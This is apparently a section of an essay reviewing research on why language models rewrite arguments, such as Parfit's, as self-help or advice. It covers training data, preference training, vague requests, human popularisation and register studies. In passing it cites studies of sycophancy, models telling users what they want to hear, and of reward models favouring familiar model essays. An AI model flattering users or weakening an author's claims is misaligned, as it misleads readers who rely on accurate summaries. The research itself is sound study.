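### Why different companies' models give similar answers

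If models learn their defaults from shared texts, models from different companies should resemble one another. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, report that they do. They gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. Answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity score between 0.71 and 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. Asked to describe some iPhone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

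In one of their examples, two models were asked for a motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help, and both produced exactly the same line: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." But both models belong to the Qwen family, and the user had asked for self-help, so the example shows neither convergence between companies nor genre collapse.

The size of the effect is disputed. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that two answers to the same request will be fairly similar even if their ideas are very different. They reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models and found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Jiang and colleagues' same-request pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence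 remains, but much less than a comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

Schaeffer and colleagues also note that nobody collected human answers for comparison. When models were asked for a metaphor involving time, 90.2% of their answers in the original data compared it to a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing what people write. Without human answers, we can't tell whether the models faithfully imitate human writing or training has narrowed their answers further.

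The convergence doesn't favour the training-text view over the preference view, even if it is as strong as Jiang and colleagues believe. Companies train on much of the same web text, and some fine-tune their models on answers from other companies' models, as Olmo 3's developers did with GPT-4's. Either practice would make models alike. But raters at different companies probably share many tastes, and typicality bias would push similar base models toward similar answers. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open, listing pretraining data, alignment and contamination among the possibilities.

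### Holding the fine-tuning data fixed

Comparing a base model with its finished assistant can't separate the two views either. The assistant has usually been through both fine-tuning and preference training, so either stage could have caused a difference between the two models. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses such comparisons to test whether post-training moves a model away from ordinary human text.

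A better test would give three copies of the same fine-tuned checkpoint different preference training. One copy would get ordinary preference pairs. Another would get pairs in which both answers belong to the same genre, so the training could not reward self-help over scholarly prose. A third would get the ordinary pairs with the preferred answer picked at random, to show what extra training does by itself. The researchers would then give the original checkpoint and all three copies the same serious arguments, with an open request such as "explain this", and score the answers for genre.

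If the training texts set the default, the original checkpoint should already produce self-help and the copies should differ little from it. If preference training is the main cause, the original should produce little self-help, and the copy trained on ordinary pairs should produce clearly more than the others. If both effects appear, repeating the experiment from a checkpoint with different fine-tuning data would show how much each contributes.

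*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) gives some reason to expect the preference stage to matter. It examined which internal features preference training strengthened in two Gemma 2 models. In the smaller model, the features strengthened most mainly concerned style and document structure, though the pattern was less clear in the larger one. This is only limited evidence about genre, which is very different from punctuation and formatting.

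An easier first step would be to score existing checkpoints for genre at each stage of training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) does this for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, across 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. The same approach could show when models first lean toward self-help, but establishing the cause would also require varying the preference training.

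Even the full experiment could mislead if other assistants wrote the example answers. Olmo 3's Instruct examples draw on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which had already been through preference training. A model that learned a self-help style from such answers would seem to confirm the training-text view, although the style might have come from the raters whose preferences shaped the older models. To rule that out, researchers would need to fine-tune at least one checkpoint on answers written by people.

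## The view that models write what people ask for

Both explanations so far attribute genre collapse to training, but models may mostly be giving people what they want. Someone who pastes in a chapter of Parfit and types "explain this" hasn't said who will read the explanation or why, and a popular treatment is a reasonable guess. If the guess is right, the result isn't genre collapse, because the user would have chosen that genre if asked.

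### Requests that leave out the reader

In interviews for *Mapping the Design Space of Human-AI Interaction in Text Summarization* (2022), people who had just written summaries said they needed to know the audience, because otherwise, as one put it, "I don't know what detail would matter to them". *Automatic summarising* (1998) treats a summary's situation, audience and use as the most important factors in its design, and notes that researchers often leave them unstated. It also advises against assuming that a summary has the same kind of reader as its source. By that standard, a model that gave everyone a sober abstract would also be guessing about its readers.

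Users often leave such gaps. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which annotators were given a complete instruction to convey through a chat window. They conveyed all of it only 34% of the time. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) used a language model to sort 600 real queries by whether they left out nothing important, something minor or something critical, and concluded that incomplete queries are common. Leaving out the intended reader of a philosophy summary is arguably a critical omission, since a summary that suits a specialist may be useless to a beginner.

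*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines what people add when their first attempt fails. The study logged three junior researchers' conversations with a deep research agent, a program that searches in many steps and writes a long report with citations. In 203 cases a researcher rephrased a question after seeing an answer, and 176 of the final versions contained information missing from the first. Among those 176 cases, the first version lacked a limit on scope in 45%, a precise term in 37%, and a preference about the answer, such as its format or the criteria it should use, in 33%. The sample includes only rephrased questions, so it can't show how often a first attempt is good enough.

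Wen and colleagues then gave three agents complete questions and versions with such details removed, and scored all the answers against the complete question. Answers to the stripped versions met the original need less well, but were no more likely to contain unsupported claims. The agents often did not notice that anything was missing, and when they did, they often went ahead without asking. Their searches drew less on the user's words and more on what they had learned in training.

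An incomplete request explains why a model has to guess, but not why it guesses self-help. If the model fills the gap from its training, we still need the two earlier explanations to account for what it adds. A human editor could ask who the summary is for. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* cites research in which people were 15 times more likely than models to ask follow-up questions.

### What people use chatbots for

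Some statistics support a model's guess that a user wants practical advice. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80%. A United Nations University summary puts practical guidance alone at around 29%. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classes 49% of messages as "asking" and concludes that people value the product most as an adviser. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the same three uses still led in August 2026, by which time more than a billion people were using ChatGPT.

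These figures cover all users, though, and someone who wants a workout plan needs a very different kind of answer from someone who pastes in an argument. The practical guidance category also includes tutoring, about a tenth of all messages, where a pleasant but inaccurate answer is a failure. Requests to edit or critique the user's own text, which are counted under writing, make up roughly another tenth. Relationships and personal reflection, which best suit a self-help tone, make up only about 2%. The usage data therefore support defaulting to practical advice much more strongly for a bare question than for a request that comes with twenty pages of philosophy.

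There is better evidence that adapting a text to its reader can help. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ReLay*, asked 50 people with no medical training to read plain-language summaries of medical reviews. Each person read three summaries written by experts. For three other reviews, each person asked a chatbot at least three questions and then read a summary that a model had written based on those questions. People understood the personalised summaries better and rated them more highly.

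The gain may not come entirely from the writing, because the participants had already discussed the research with the chatbot and everyone read the expert versions first. Personalisation could add false statements and reinforce a reader's biases. Chan and colleagues cite earlier work in which readers rated human and model summaries about equally but understood the human ones better. Still, an accessible version benefits someone who would never have opened the original review. The model in this experiment also had much more information than an open brief would have given it, since each reader's questions showed what that reader wanted to know.

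### Human writers did it first

Journalists were turning research papers into another genre long before chatbots. *Accommodating Science* (Fahnestock, 1986) compares reports in the journal *Science* with short articles on the same research in a popular magazine from the same publisher. She argues that a change of audience brings a change of genre. Researchers write papers mainly to argue that their observations are valid, while popular articles celebrate those observations as marvels or for their practical uses.

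Scientific claims are stated with more certainty when magazines report them. A biologist who discovered a flesh-eating tropical bee wrote that the bees "appear" to break meat down with a secretion, and that his observations suggested they pass food to other workers. The magazine reported both as fact. It also said this was the only bee species unable to carry pollen, which he had not claimed. Fahnestock argues that scientists hedge because experts may challenge them, whereas journalists don't expect such challenges and a heavily hedged finding is hard to celebrate.

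Her most serious example concerns a 1980 paper on mathematical ability by the psychologists Camilla Benbow and Julian Stanley. They wrote that they favoured the hypothesis that sex differences in mathematical achievement result from superior male ability, but conceded that their data fitted many alternatives. *Newsweek* quoted the hypothesis word for word as their conclusion, without the opening words "We favor the hypothesis that", which showed that they had not committed themselves to it.

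Fahnestock also uses stasis theory to explain why popular writing drifts toward advice. Ancient teachers of rhetoric devised the theory to order the questions at issue in legal argument, and she adapts it to public debate. People first ask whether something is so, then what caused it, then whether it is good or bad, and finally what to do about it. *Time* affirmed the sex difference in its first sentence, asked about the reason in its second, and ended with a recommendation for girls. Fahnestock thinks that even a faithful translation for the public wouldn't stop this progression, because readers would ask the later questions themselves.

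This is probably the best defence of the self-help rewrite. "What should I do, then?" is an obvious question after Parfit's argument, and the rewrite answers it before the reader asks. But a model can give that answer after an accurate account of the argument, rather than in place of one. Fahnestock chose her pairs to illustrate a pattern and didn't count how often it occurs.

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the original papers and 668 news stories. It counted three kinds of exaggeration: advice more direct or explicit than the paper's, stronger causal claims from correlational data, and stronger conclusions about humans from research on animals, cells or simulations.

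| Overstatement relative to the paper | Press releases | News, if the press release overstated | News, if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The advice row is the closest to self-help, since the top level of the coding scheme was explicit advice to the reader or the general public. The universities' own press releases gave stronger advice than the papers in 40% of cases, so journalists weren't responsible for all of the exaggeration. The study is observational, and an exciting topic might lead both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. But the pattern is what one would expect if people who work from a summary mostly repeat its mistakes.

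Sumner and colleagues found little sign that journalists pass over careful press releases, though a defender of popularisation might argue that nobody would read the careful version. Press releases with exaggerated advice led to at least one news story 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the others, a difference small enough to be chance. The few press releases that attached caveats to causal claims did at least as well as those without. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, report a later fall in overstated causal claims, so the practice can evidently change.

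Human writers also turn philosophy into self-help. In *Whither philosophy?*, Siobhan Lyons complains that the discipline is caught between impenetrable specialisation and shallow self-help. One of her examples is a 2019 article by Kiran Kodithala about the Übermensch, Nietzsche's idea of a higher type of human being. Kodithala calls becoming one "quite simple", says it takes believing in yourself and not worrying about the world, and suggests Steve Jobs as a possible example. The article is very close to the self-help version of Parfit.

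Lyons also blames academics for writing mostly for one another and leaving the public to look elsewhere. She accepts that popular books may be useful and introduce people to philosophers they would not otherwise read. But she objects that such books require too little critical thought, and that making readers feel better isn't the aim of philosophy. Erik Baker, writing in The Drift, finds an inspirational and instructional tone even in philosophy books from academic presses.

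Writing for a wide readership doesn't require this tone. Becca Rothfeld's *In the Shallows*, published in The Yale Review, praises academics such as Kwame Anthony Appiah, whose public writing demands a lot of readers.

The human precedents show what writers tend to do when they are trying to reach the public. Fahnestock's journalists had that job, and Kodithala presumably meant to write advice. A user who types "summarise this" may not want a popular version, so we can use the precedents to excuse a model only if we assume that the user asked for one.

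### The assistant's tone as a product decision

How soothing or bossy an assistant sounds depends partly on the company that makes it. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (March 2026) announced an update to ChatGPT's most-used model. OpenAI admitted that the previous version, GPT-5.2 Instant, could sound "cringe" and make unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions, and said the new one cut back on phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* reports that people on Reddit had felt "infantilized" by replies that treated them as panicking when they only wanted information, and that some had cancelled their subscriptions.

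OpenAI illustrated the change with a user who asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. The old model began its answer with "you're not broken". The new one dropped that line but still wrote early on that the problem usually isn't something wrong with the person, and it ended by calling the problem "Not a personal failure." It also gave nine numbered explanations, up from six. In this example, at least, the update changed the phrasing much more than the genre. But a question about one's love life invites some advice, and OpenAI published no figures on how often either model used a therapeutic tone.

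The complaints are hard to explain on the request view because they came from people who got a therapeutic tone they had neither asked for nor wanted. OpenAI's response shows that a developer can reduce this tone, but the complaints don't show which stage of training produced it. They also concern replies to users, not rewrites of texts. When a model tells a lonely user to take a breath, it has no author's commitments to drop, so the complaints are only indirect evidence about what happens to a pasted argument.

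The same update reduced "unnecessary caveats", by which OpenAI mainly meant the model's own disclaimers before an answer. The "may" in Parfit's argument is different because it is part of the claim. Training against disclaimers might make a model less likely to keep such words, but that is speculation, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't address it. ChatGPT users can also adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm in the settings, which lets them make a lasting request about tone but not about genre.

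### What the reader of a summary can't see

People often ask for a summary because they haven't read the original, so they can't tell when the summary has turned a possibility into an instruction or dropped a condition. A buyer can usually recognise a self-help book by its cover and its place in the shop, but a chatbot's answer appears in the same window whether it is an abstract or a pep talk. Fahnestock quotes a foreword from 1948 in which Albert Einstein warned that popular science can give readers a "deceptive illusion of comprehension". *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* describes a small case in which a generic paraphrase replaces a technical term such as "NP-hard". This makes the sentence less precise, and a reader who never knew the term won't notice the change.

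On this view, a clear brief would have kept the argument from turning into self-help. The user could have taken a few seconds to add "for a philosophy seminar, and keep every condition". How well models follow such instructions needs to be tested, but it seems unfair to blame a model for missing a purpose that nobody mentioned.

This reply relies most on the users who are least able to ask for what they need. A user must already suspect that an argument has conditions before asking a model to keep them. The users in Wen and colleagues' sample were researchers, and more than a third of their incomplete questions still lacked the right technical term.

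A request to "explain this" leaves the genre and register open, but it still specifies which text to explain. An easy version for general readers can keep the whole argument, as the plain rewrite of Parfit does. The view that models write what people ask for justifies chatty wording, and perhaps a practical suggestion at the end, but not turning "it may be rational" into an order.

### Comparing an open brief with a specialist one

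Researchers could test the request view by giving a model the same chapter with two different prompts, "summarise this" and "summarise this for a philosopher who works on personal identity". They would set the same length for both summaries and score genre and commitments separately. If the model still writes self-help for the philosopher, the reason can't be that the user didn't say who the summary was for.

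A large drop would be harder to interpret, because the other two views also predict one. A third brief would help, such as "summarise this for someone who has never read any philosophy". If a model with an open brief is guessing that the reader is a beginner, its answers should look like the ones it writes for a beginner. If they contain more self-help than that, the guess can't explain the excess. Giving human writers the open brief would help too, since a model that produces self-help no more often than they do may only be following an ordinary convention.

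Wen and colleagues' scoring method could be adapted to measure how often the popular guess is right. Users would write down their intended reader and purpose before the experiment. Researchers would withhold that note from the model, then judge its open-brief answer against the note.

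## Whether model prose moves toward self-help or toward formal exposition

Most measurements of model prose show its wording moving toward formal and impersonal writing, rather than toward the popular advice that the preference, training-text and request views are meant to explain. Few of these measurements concern rewritten arguments, but if the pattern holds there too, models either turn philosophy into self-help less often than the Parfit example suggests, or do it without sounding like a self-help book.

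### How linguists measure register

The word "you" is common in self-help, but also in recipes and phone calls, so counting it alone can't identify the genre. Multidimensional analysis, which Biber introduced in 1988, looks at many features together. A linguist counts 67 features of grammar and vocabulary, such as pronouns, past-tense verbs and nominalisations (nouns like "realisation", made from verbs or adjectives), in a varied collection of texts. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, then finds groups of features that rise and fall together. For example, past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns fall into the same group because both are common in fiction and rare in legal contracts. Biber interpreted this group as a scale from narrative to non-narrative writing. A text's score on a scale is the sum of its standardised counts for the features in that group.

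Biber found six scales along which texts vary. The first runs from involved writing, with many second-person pronouns, present-tense verbs and verbs like "believe", to informational writing, with many nouns and long words. The fourth measures overt persuasion. A self-help chapter should be more involved than a philosophy paper, and probably more overtly persuasive.

The scales can be misleading as a check on meaning. "May", "might" and "could" count toward involvement, and "if" clauses count toward persuasion. A rewrite that cut the "if" and the "may" from Parfit's argument would therefore score as slightly more informational and slightly less persuasive, even though it was less faithful to the original.

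### Models that continue a human text

In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) used multidimensional analysis to compare 16 models with human writers. They gave each model the first 500 words of a text and compared its continuation with the human author's. The English texts came from a corpus of contemporary British writing that includes journalism, academic prose and several kinds of fiction. Human texts themselves become more informational in the second part, so the researchers scaled each model's shift by the variation between the two human parts.

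Most models wrote more informational English than the human authors did. They also spelled out what they were referring to, while people more often relied on the reader to know the time and place. But most models moved away from the style Biber called abstract, which is full of passive verbs and typical of technical writing, so they did not move toward academic prose in every respect.

Milička and colleagues ran the same test in Czech, using eight scales that linguists had developed for that language, and found larger shifts than in English. Most models addressed the reader less and wrote in a more factual, less attitudinal way, which is a move away from self-help. But they also shifted toward the general over the particular and the future over the past, which would suit a book of advice.

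The researchers don't think there is a single "AI language". Models have their own habits, and some reproduced the human style very closely, but most drifted from it in similar directions.

Base models generally came closer to human English than models tuned to follow instructions. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest. Its tuned version failed badly on some texts, which clustered at an extremely informational point on the first scale. This suggests that post-training moves prose away from ordinary human writing and toward formality, which fits the bias toward jargon that researchers have found in reward models better than it fits a bias toward self-help. However, the base model received only the text, while the tuned model was also instructed to continue it in the same style for at least 5,000 words.

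The study also compares two versions of GPT-3.5, one that completes text and one that chats. On the first two scales, the chat version shifted mainly in fiction, while journalism and academic prose stayed about where they were. A philosophy paper may therefore have little room to become more formal. But Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) explain in *AI Brown and AI Koditex* that developers had tuned the completion version to follow instructions too, so the comparison is weak evidence about base models.

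The assistant's role also affected the prose. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the long set of standing instructions that ChatGPT used in 2023, its English resembled GPT-4's more than its own under a short prompt. Sampling temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable next words, had no systematic effect. This is mild evidence that sharpening alone does not change register, though in each case 500 words of human text had already set the register.

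### Models that write from a description

*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can work out a suitable register for themselves. A model asked to continue 500 words of romance can copy the pattern in that text, so the study gave models only a description of the task, such as the abstract of a paper whose introduction they had to write. It tested seven open-weight, instruction-tuned models on conversation, introductions to computational linguistics papers, wikiHow instructions, amateur fiction and BBC news.

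Nieth and colleagues counted Biber's 67 features in every text. They measured the distance between the human and model distributions of these counts with maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. In all five registers, every model's texts were further from the human texts than two samples of human texts were from each other. Putting up to three human examples in the prompt usually reduced this distance only a little.

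Of the five registers, wikiHow's instructions are the closest to self-help. Even there, the models used longer words and more nominalisations than the human writers and tended to be less overtly persuasive, which made them sound less like a coach.

In academic introductions, however, all the models except Apertus tended to write more narratively than human authors do. By contrast, *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) reports that ChatGPT avoids narration and varies its register less than people do. How much a model narrates seems to depend on the model and the task.

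### Models that rewrite someone else's text

For *Voice Under Revision* (2026), van Nuenen had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories, taken from oral histories, Reddit and similar sources. He measured 13 markers of style, and all three models moved all 13 in the same direction. When the prompt asked them to improve the story while preserving its meaning, the average changes included:

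| Marker | Change |
|---|---|
| Contractions | −31% |
| First-person pronouns | −9% |
| Function words (such as "the" and "of") | −8% |
| Word length | +8.5% |
| Emotion words | +14% |
| Variety of vocabulary (one of several measures) | +53% |
| Commas | +67% |

Except for the rise in emotion words, these changes move the prose away from chatty self-help. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found a similar loss of personal language in argumentative essays, where people who wrote with a model used half as many pronouns as those who wrote alone.

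Replacing "improve" with "rewrite" made little difference. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone cut the average effect by 32%, but most markers still moved in the same direction. The request was better at limiting what models add, such as emotion words, than at preserving what they remove, such as first-person pronouns. It could also backfire. One person had written plainly about messaging a stranger who seemed unhappy. Claude was asked to preserve the author's voice, but it added the line "Something inside me shifted" and ended with a reflection on a small act of kindness.

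Most of these stories were informal to begin with, so they had a lot of room to become more formal. Contractions fell most in transcribed speech and rose slightly in written recollections that were already formal. Van Nuenen takes this as a sign that models move both informal and formal texts toward a common register. If so, a rewrite could make a philosophy paper chattier.

The evidence from scholarly texts doesn't show model prose moving toward self-help. For *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) asked GPT-3.5 to improve 3,000 passages from computational linguistics papers, using requests that colleagues and students said they often made. The new versions had longer and more complex words. In a pilot study, 20 experts rated the improved passages as more understandable and exciting overall, so formal wording doesn't necessarily put readers off. But GPT-3.5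 is an old model, and someone who asks it to polish a paper presumably wants the result to sound like a paper, while a request like "Explain this" doesn't indicate a genre.

Rewriting made vocabulary less varied in the papers and more varied in van Nuenen's stories, which is compatible with a common register. *Research Borderlands* (2025) also hints at one. When models adapted papers for other research communities, they usually got the vocabulary right but moved each of the other measures in the same direction, whatever the target. They shortened introductions even for machine learning, where introductions run longer than average. If models were guessing what each reader wanted, as the request view holds, they should have lengthened some introductions and shortened others.

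### Essays that move toward proposals

A text can become more formal and still turn into advice, so measures of wording can't determine its genre. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied what models argue and how they organise it. It compared 23,381 essays by five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 1,039 human responses to 195 New York Times debates (median length 352 words) and 448 human responses to 61 Boston Review forums (median length 1,150 words). The models wrote from a debate question, not an existing text, so the study is indirect evidence about genre collapse.

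Kim and colleagues had a judge model extract each essay's main argument and decide which arguments substantially overlapped. When the models received only the question, 3.4% of their main arguments in the newspaper debates were unique within the debate, compared with 65.3% of people's. In the Boston Review forums, the figures were 18.4% and 78.6%. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, since editors have reason to invite people who disagree.

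One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models recommended maintaining basic hygiene but no longer pursuing total sterility, as did two of the nine human writers. A human writer made the argument closest to self-help, that peace comes from accepting life's messiness. Only one of the models produced anything like it, and only when the researchers asked for a varied set of essays.

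The models' supporting claims were also more alike. In 16 debates where people and models shared a main argument, 41.0% of people's supporting claims were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. People tended to mention a particular case, such as Hurricane Sandy, or a concrete remedy, such as physically separated bicycle lanes. Models more often appealed to unnamed research, abstract concepts or broad institutional reforms. Self-help is general too, but it is less cautious than the models' essays, which hedged more than people's. On questions with two clear sides, 63.4% of the models' essays took a strong stand, compared with 76.1% of people's.

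The judge model then labelled each paragraph's role. Kim and colleagues call a paragraph a proposal if it advocates a specific course of action, such as investing in public transport. The table gives the percentage of supporting paragraphs that were followed by another supporting paragraph or by a proposal.

| What followed a supporting paragraph | People, New York Times | Models, New York Times | People, Boston Review | Models, Boston Review |
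|---|---|---|---|---|
| More support | 50.5% | 36.0% | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| A proposal | 12.3% | 29.4% | 7.2% | 17.7% |

So the models moved from reasons to recommendations more than twice as often as people did. This is the best numerical evidence that models tend to structure arguments toward advice, but most of the advice is for governments and institutions, such as a proposal to fund public transport, rather than for readers on how to live.

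The labels are also unreliable. Two human annotators gave a paragraph exactly the same set of roles only 54.2% of the time, and the judge model matched the agreed labels 51.3% of the time. Random errors would tend to make any difference between people and models look smaller. But if the judge was more likely to label a paragraph as a proposal when it was in a model's smooth prose, that bias could have produced part of the difference.

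The models' essays may be formal in wording, but they are more argumentative than human ones, so "exposition" doesn't describe them well either. Kim and colleagues use the word for paragraphs that explain something without arguing for it, and the models wrote fewer of those than people did. The models also opened with a direct claim more often and spent more of the essay arguing.

When Kim and colleagues told each model to write a set of essays as different as possible, the share of unique main arguments rose to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini. But each model covered only 50% to 55% of the distinct arguments that people had made in the newspaper debates. Together, the five models covered 73.9%. They covered 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that one person had made. Many of the models' new arguments matched none that the human writers had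 made.

The request changed the essays' structure much less. Argumentation made up 89.7% of paragraphs in the varied essays, compared with 71.5% in people's essays. The figure was almost the same, 89.1%, when the model received a human writer's main argument, background and tone and had to write as that person. Users can evidently change the opinion a model expresses more easily than the kind of essay it writes.

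Kim and colleagues also tested whether automatic evaluators reward these habits. They used two reward models trained on human preferences, a language model used as a general judge in two ways, a judge of argument quality, and a reward model for creative writing. Each of the six favoured essays whose main argument appeared elsewhere in the same group over essays whose main argument was unique, in 59% to 75% of debates. Only the creative-writing model's result for human essays could easily have been due to chance.

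The evaluators' preference for model essays was stronger. When a person and a model had made equivalent main arguments, five of the six evaluators favoured the model's essay in at least 89% of debates. Both reward models trained on general human preferences favoured it in every debate. The sixth evaluator, the creative-writing model, had no clear preference. Training on such scores would probably reinforce both the common arguments and the models' way of presenting them.

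This supports the view that preference training favours the familiar, but it doesn't isolate typicality bias. An argument may be common because it is good, and the model's essay may be clearer. Kim and colleagues also didn't ask people to rate the essays.

### Philosophers who wanted more conviction

Philosophers' complaints about language models are hard to reconcile with a simple pull toward self-help. Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, interviewed 21 professional philosophers in the United States, some of whom tried GPT-4 during the interview. The philosophers found models "bland", "boring" and "cowardly". In their experience, a model would set out all sides of a question and avoid judging between them, whereas a self-help author wants the reader to act on a message.

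The philosophers were describing conversations with models that are now old, not rewritten texts, but one of their complaints applies more widely. They found the answers abstract and imprecise, and pointed out that a change of wording that looks trivial to a layperson can matter to a philosopher. A model that is imprecise in this way could drop the "may" from Parfit's argument without adding any encouragement.

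Potash (2026) describes the opposite problem in *An Anatomy of AI Criticism*. He asked Claude for a book on how AI could improve people's lives, in the style of "smooth self-help", but over a conversation with 30 outputs of about a thousand words each, the prose filled up with business language and strings of compound nouns. A chapter on learning contained the line "Robust expert fluency demands engraved understanding". The early chapters were coherent, and Potash thinks the extraordinary length of the conversation was partly responsible for the decline. He was also using an early model, so current ones may not break down in this way.

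The book still had the topics and outlook of self-help. It included chapters on self-improvement and on understanding yourself better, and Potash describes its optimism as "insane yet anodyne". He had asked for self-help, so this isn't genre collapse, but it shows that a text can keep the genre's purpose and subject matter without its voice.

### Formal wording with a general lesson

These results might fit together if models make the wording more formal while steering the structure toward general lessons and recommendations. Register and genre would then move in different directions. Applied to Parfit, the result might look like this, in a version written for illustration:

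> Long-term planning should reflect how psychologically connected a person is to their future self. Recognising that this connectedness varies helps people make more balanced decisions throughout their lives.

The passage reads like a consultant's memo. It isn't self-help, because it never uses "you" and contains no steps or encouragement. But it still turns a claim about what may be rational into a recommendation, and adds a benefit that Parfit never promised. It keeps the idea that connectedness comes in degrees but omits the condition, the "may" and the warning about imprudence. This would count as genre collapse, though into professional advice rather than self-help.

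Van Nuenen's study comes closest to showing both changes in the same texts. Besides the 13 markers, he measured how narrators present their experience. In the models' rewrites, abstract nouns and hindsight phrases such as "looking back" and "I now realize" became more common, while causal connectives such as "because" and "therefore" became rarer. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice removed most of the rise in abstract nouns, but hindsight still increased and causal connectives still declined. Arguments use these connectives to link reasons to conclusions, so losing them could do more damage in an argument than in a story.

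One of van Nuenen's examples shows the predicted combination of more formal wording and stronger advice. A chief financial officer, talking about his career, had said "I wouldn't just shut yourself off to those opportunities". Gemini replaced his casual speech with what van Nuenen calls "polished advisory prose" and wrote "I urge you never to close yourself off to the unknown". The speaker was already giving advice, so Gemini intensified an existing lesson rather than inventing one.

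Fiction provides better evidence that structure can change independently of wording. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran et al., 2026) compared 10,272 human short stories with stories that five models wrote from the same premises. The models' stories stated their themes and morals more explicitly, and their narrators were more likely to comment on a theme directly. Human writers more often left it unclear whether the protagonist had chosen rightly. A classifier that used only narrative features, such as plot and theme, could tell human stories from model stories almost as well as one that also used stylistic features. It could still tell them apart after the researchers had edited the style. So a prompt or an edit that fixes the wording might not change the tendency to moralise.

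This account draws on different tasks, which weakens it. Models rewrote anecdotes in one study, answered policy questions in another and made up stories in a third. Opinion pieces often include a proposal and short stories often have a theme, so models may be overdoing what each genre already contains. If so, they might overdo the objections and distinctions in a philosophy paper and add no advice. Peters and Chin-Yee looked for recommendations that models had added to summaries of scientific texts, but the most common change they found was a broader claim.

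Researchers could test the account with philosophical arguments that recommend nothing, preparing each one as both a journal article and a lecture transcript. Models and human writers would explain them in response to the same open request. Linguists would place every original and rewrite on Biber's first scale. Readers who didn't know who had written each text would mark any lesson or recommendation that wasn't in the source, and note whether it was addressed to the reader personally or to people and institutions in general.

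The account would gain strong support if the same rewrites added more advice than the human versions and were at least as informational as their source. If the added advice appeared mainly in rewrites that had become chattier, models would be producing ordinary self-help. If the articles became less formal while the transcripts became more formal, van Nuenen's common register would describe the wording better. If the models added no more advice than human writers did, the tendency toward proposals in opinion essays would probably not extend to philosophy.

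## What rewriting does to claims, certainty and conclusions

A change of wording matters much less if the argument stays the same. A chatty or bureaucratic summary of Parfit could still make his claim in other words, as the plain rewrite of his argument does. But models may often change the claim as well, and if they do, the new register may or may not be the cause.

### Seven ways to change Parfit's claim

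The table takes phrases from the compressed version of Parfit's argument and makes one change at a time.

| Change | Original wording | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a condition | "If our reasons to care about our own future rest on psychological connectedness" | Our reasons to care about our own future rest on psychological connectedness. |
| Turning "may" into "is" | "it may be rational" | It is rational. |
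| Turning a degree into an absolute | "care somewhat less about our distant future" | Our distant future is no concern of ours. |
| Turning a general claim into advice | "care somewhat less about our distant future" | Stop worrying about your pension. |
| Turning a description into a prescription | connectedness "comes in degrees" | We should stay closely connected to our future selves. |
| Deleting the reply to an objection | "Great imprudence may still be wrong." | (nothing) |
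| Reading a technical term in its everyday sense | "psychological connectedness" | Feeling close to your future self |

The sentence about imprudence answers the objection that the argument would excuse recklessness. An editor who deletes it leaves the reader knowing less, but the rest of the passage stays as cautious as before. Deleting the "if" or the "may" would commit the author to a stronger claim than he wrote. So an editor who is short of space will usually misrepresent an author less by cutting a whole claim than by cutting qualifiers from the claims she keeps. In this passage, though, the easiest claim to cut is the one about imprudence, which protects readers from bad advice.

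*From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* (2026) draws on the linguist Ken Hyland's studies of research articles to argue that words such as "may" and "suggests" can define a claim. But some hedges are dispensable. Hyland also found that expressions of doubt vary with disciplinary convention, and "it seems to me" in a philosophy paper may be little more than politeness. The "may" in the Parfit passage does change the claim. A critic who showed that the case for lesser concern was inconclusive would have an objection to "it is rational", but someone who had written only "it may be rational" could agree with her.

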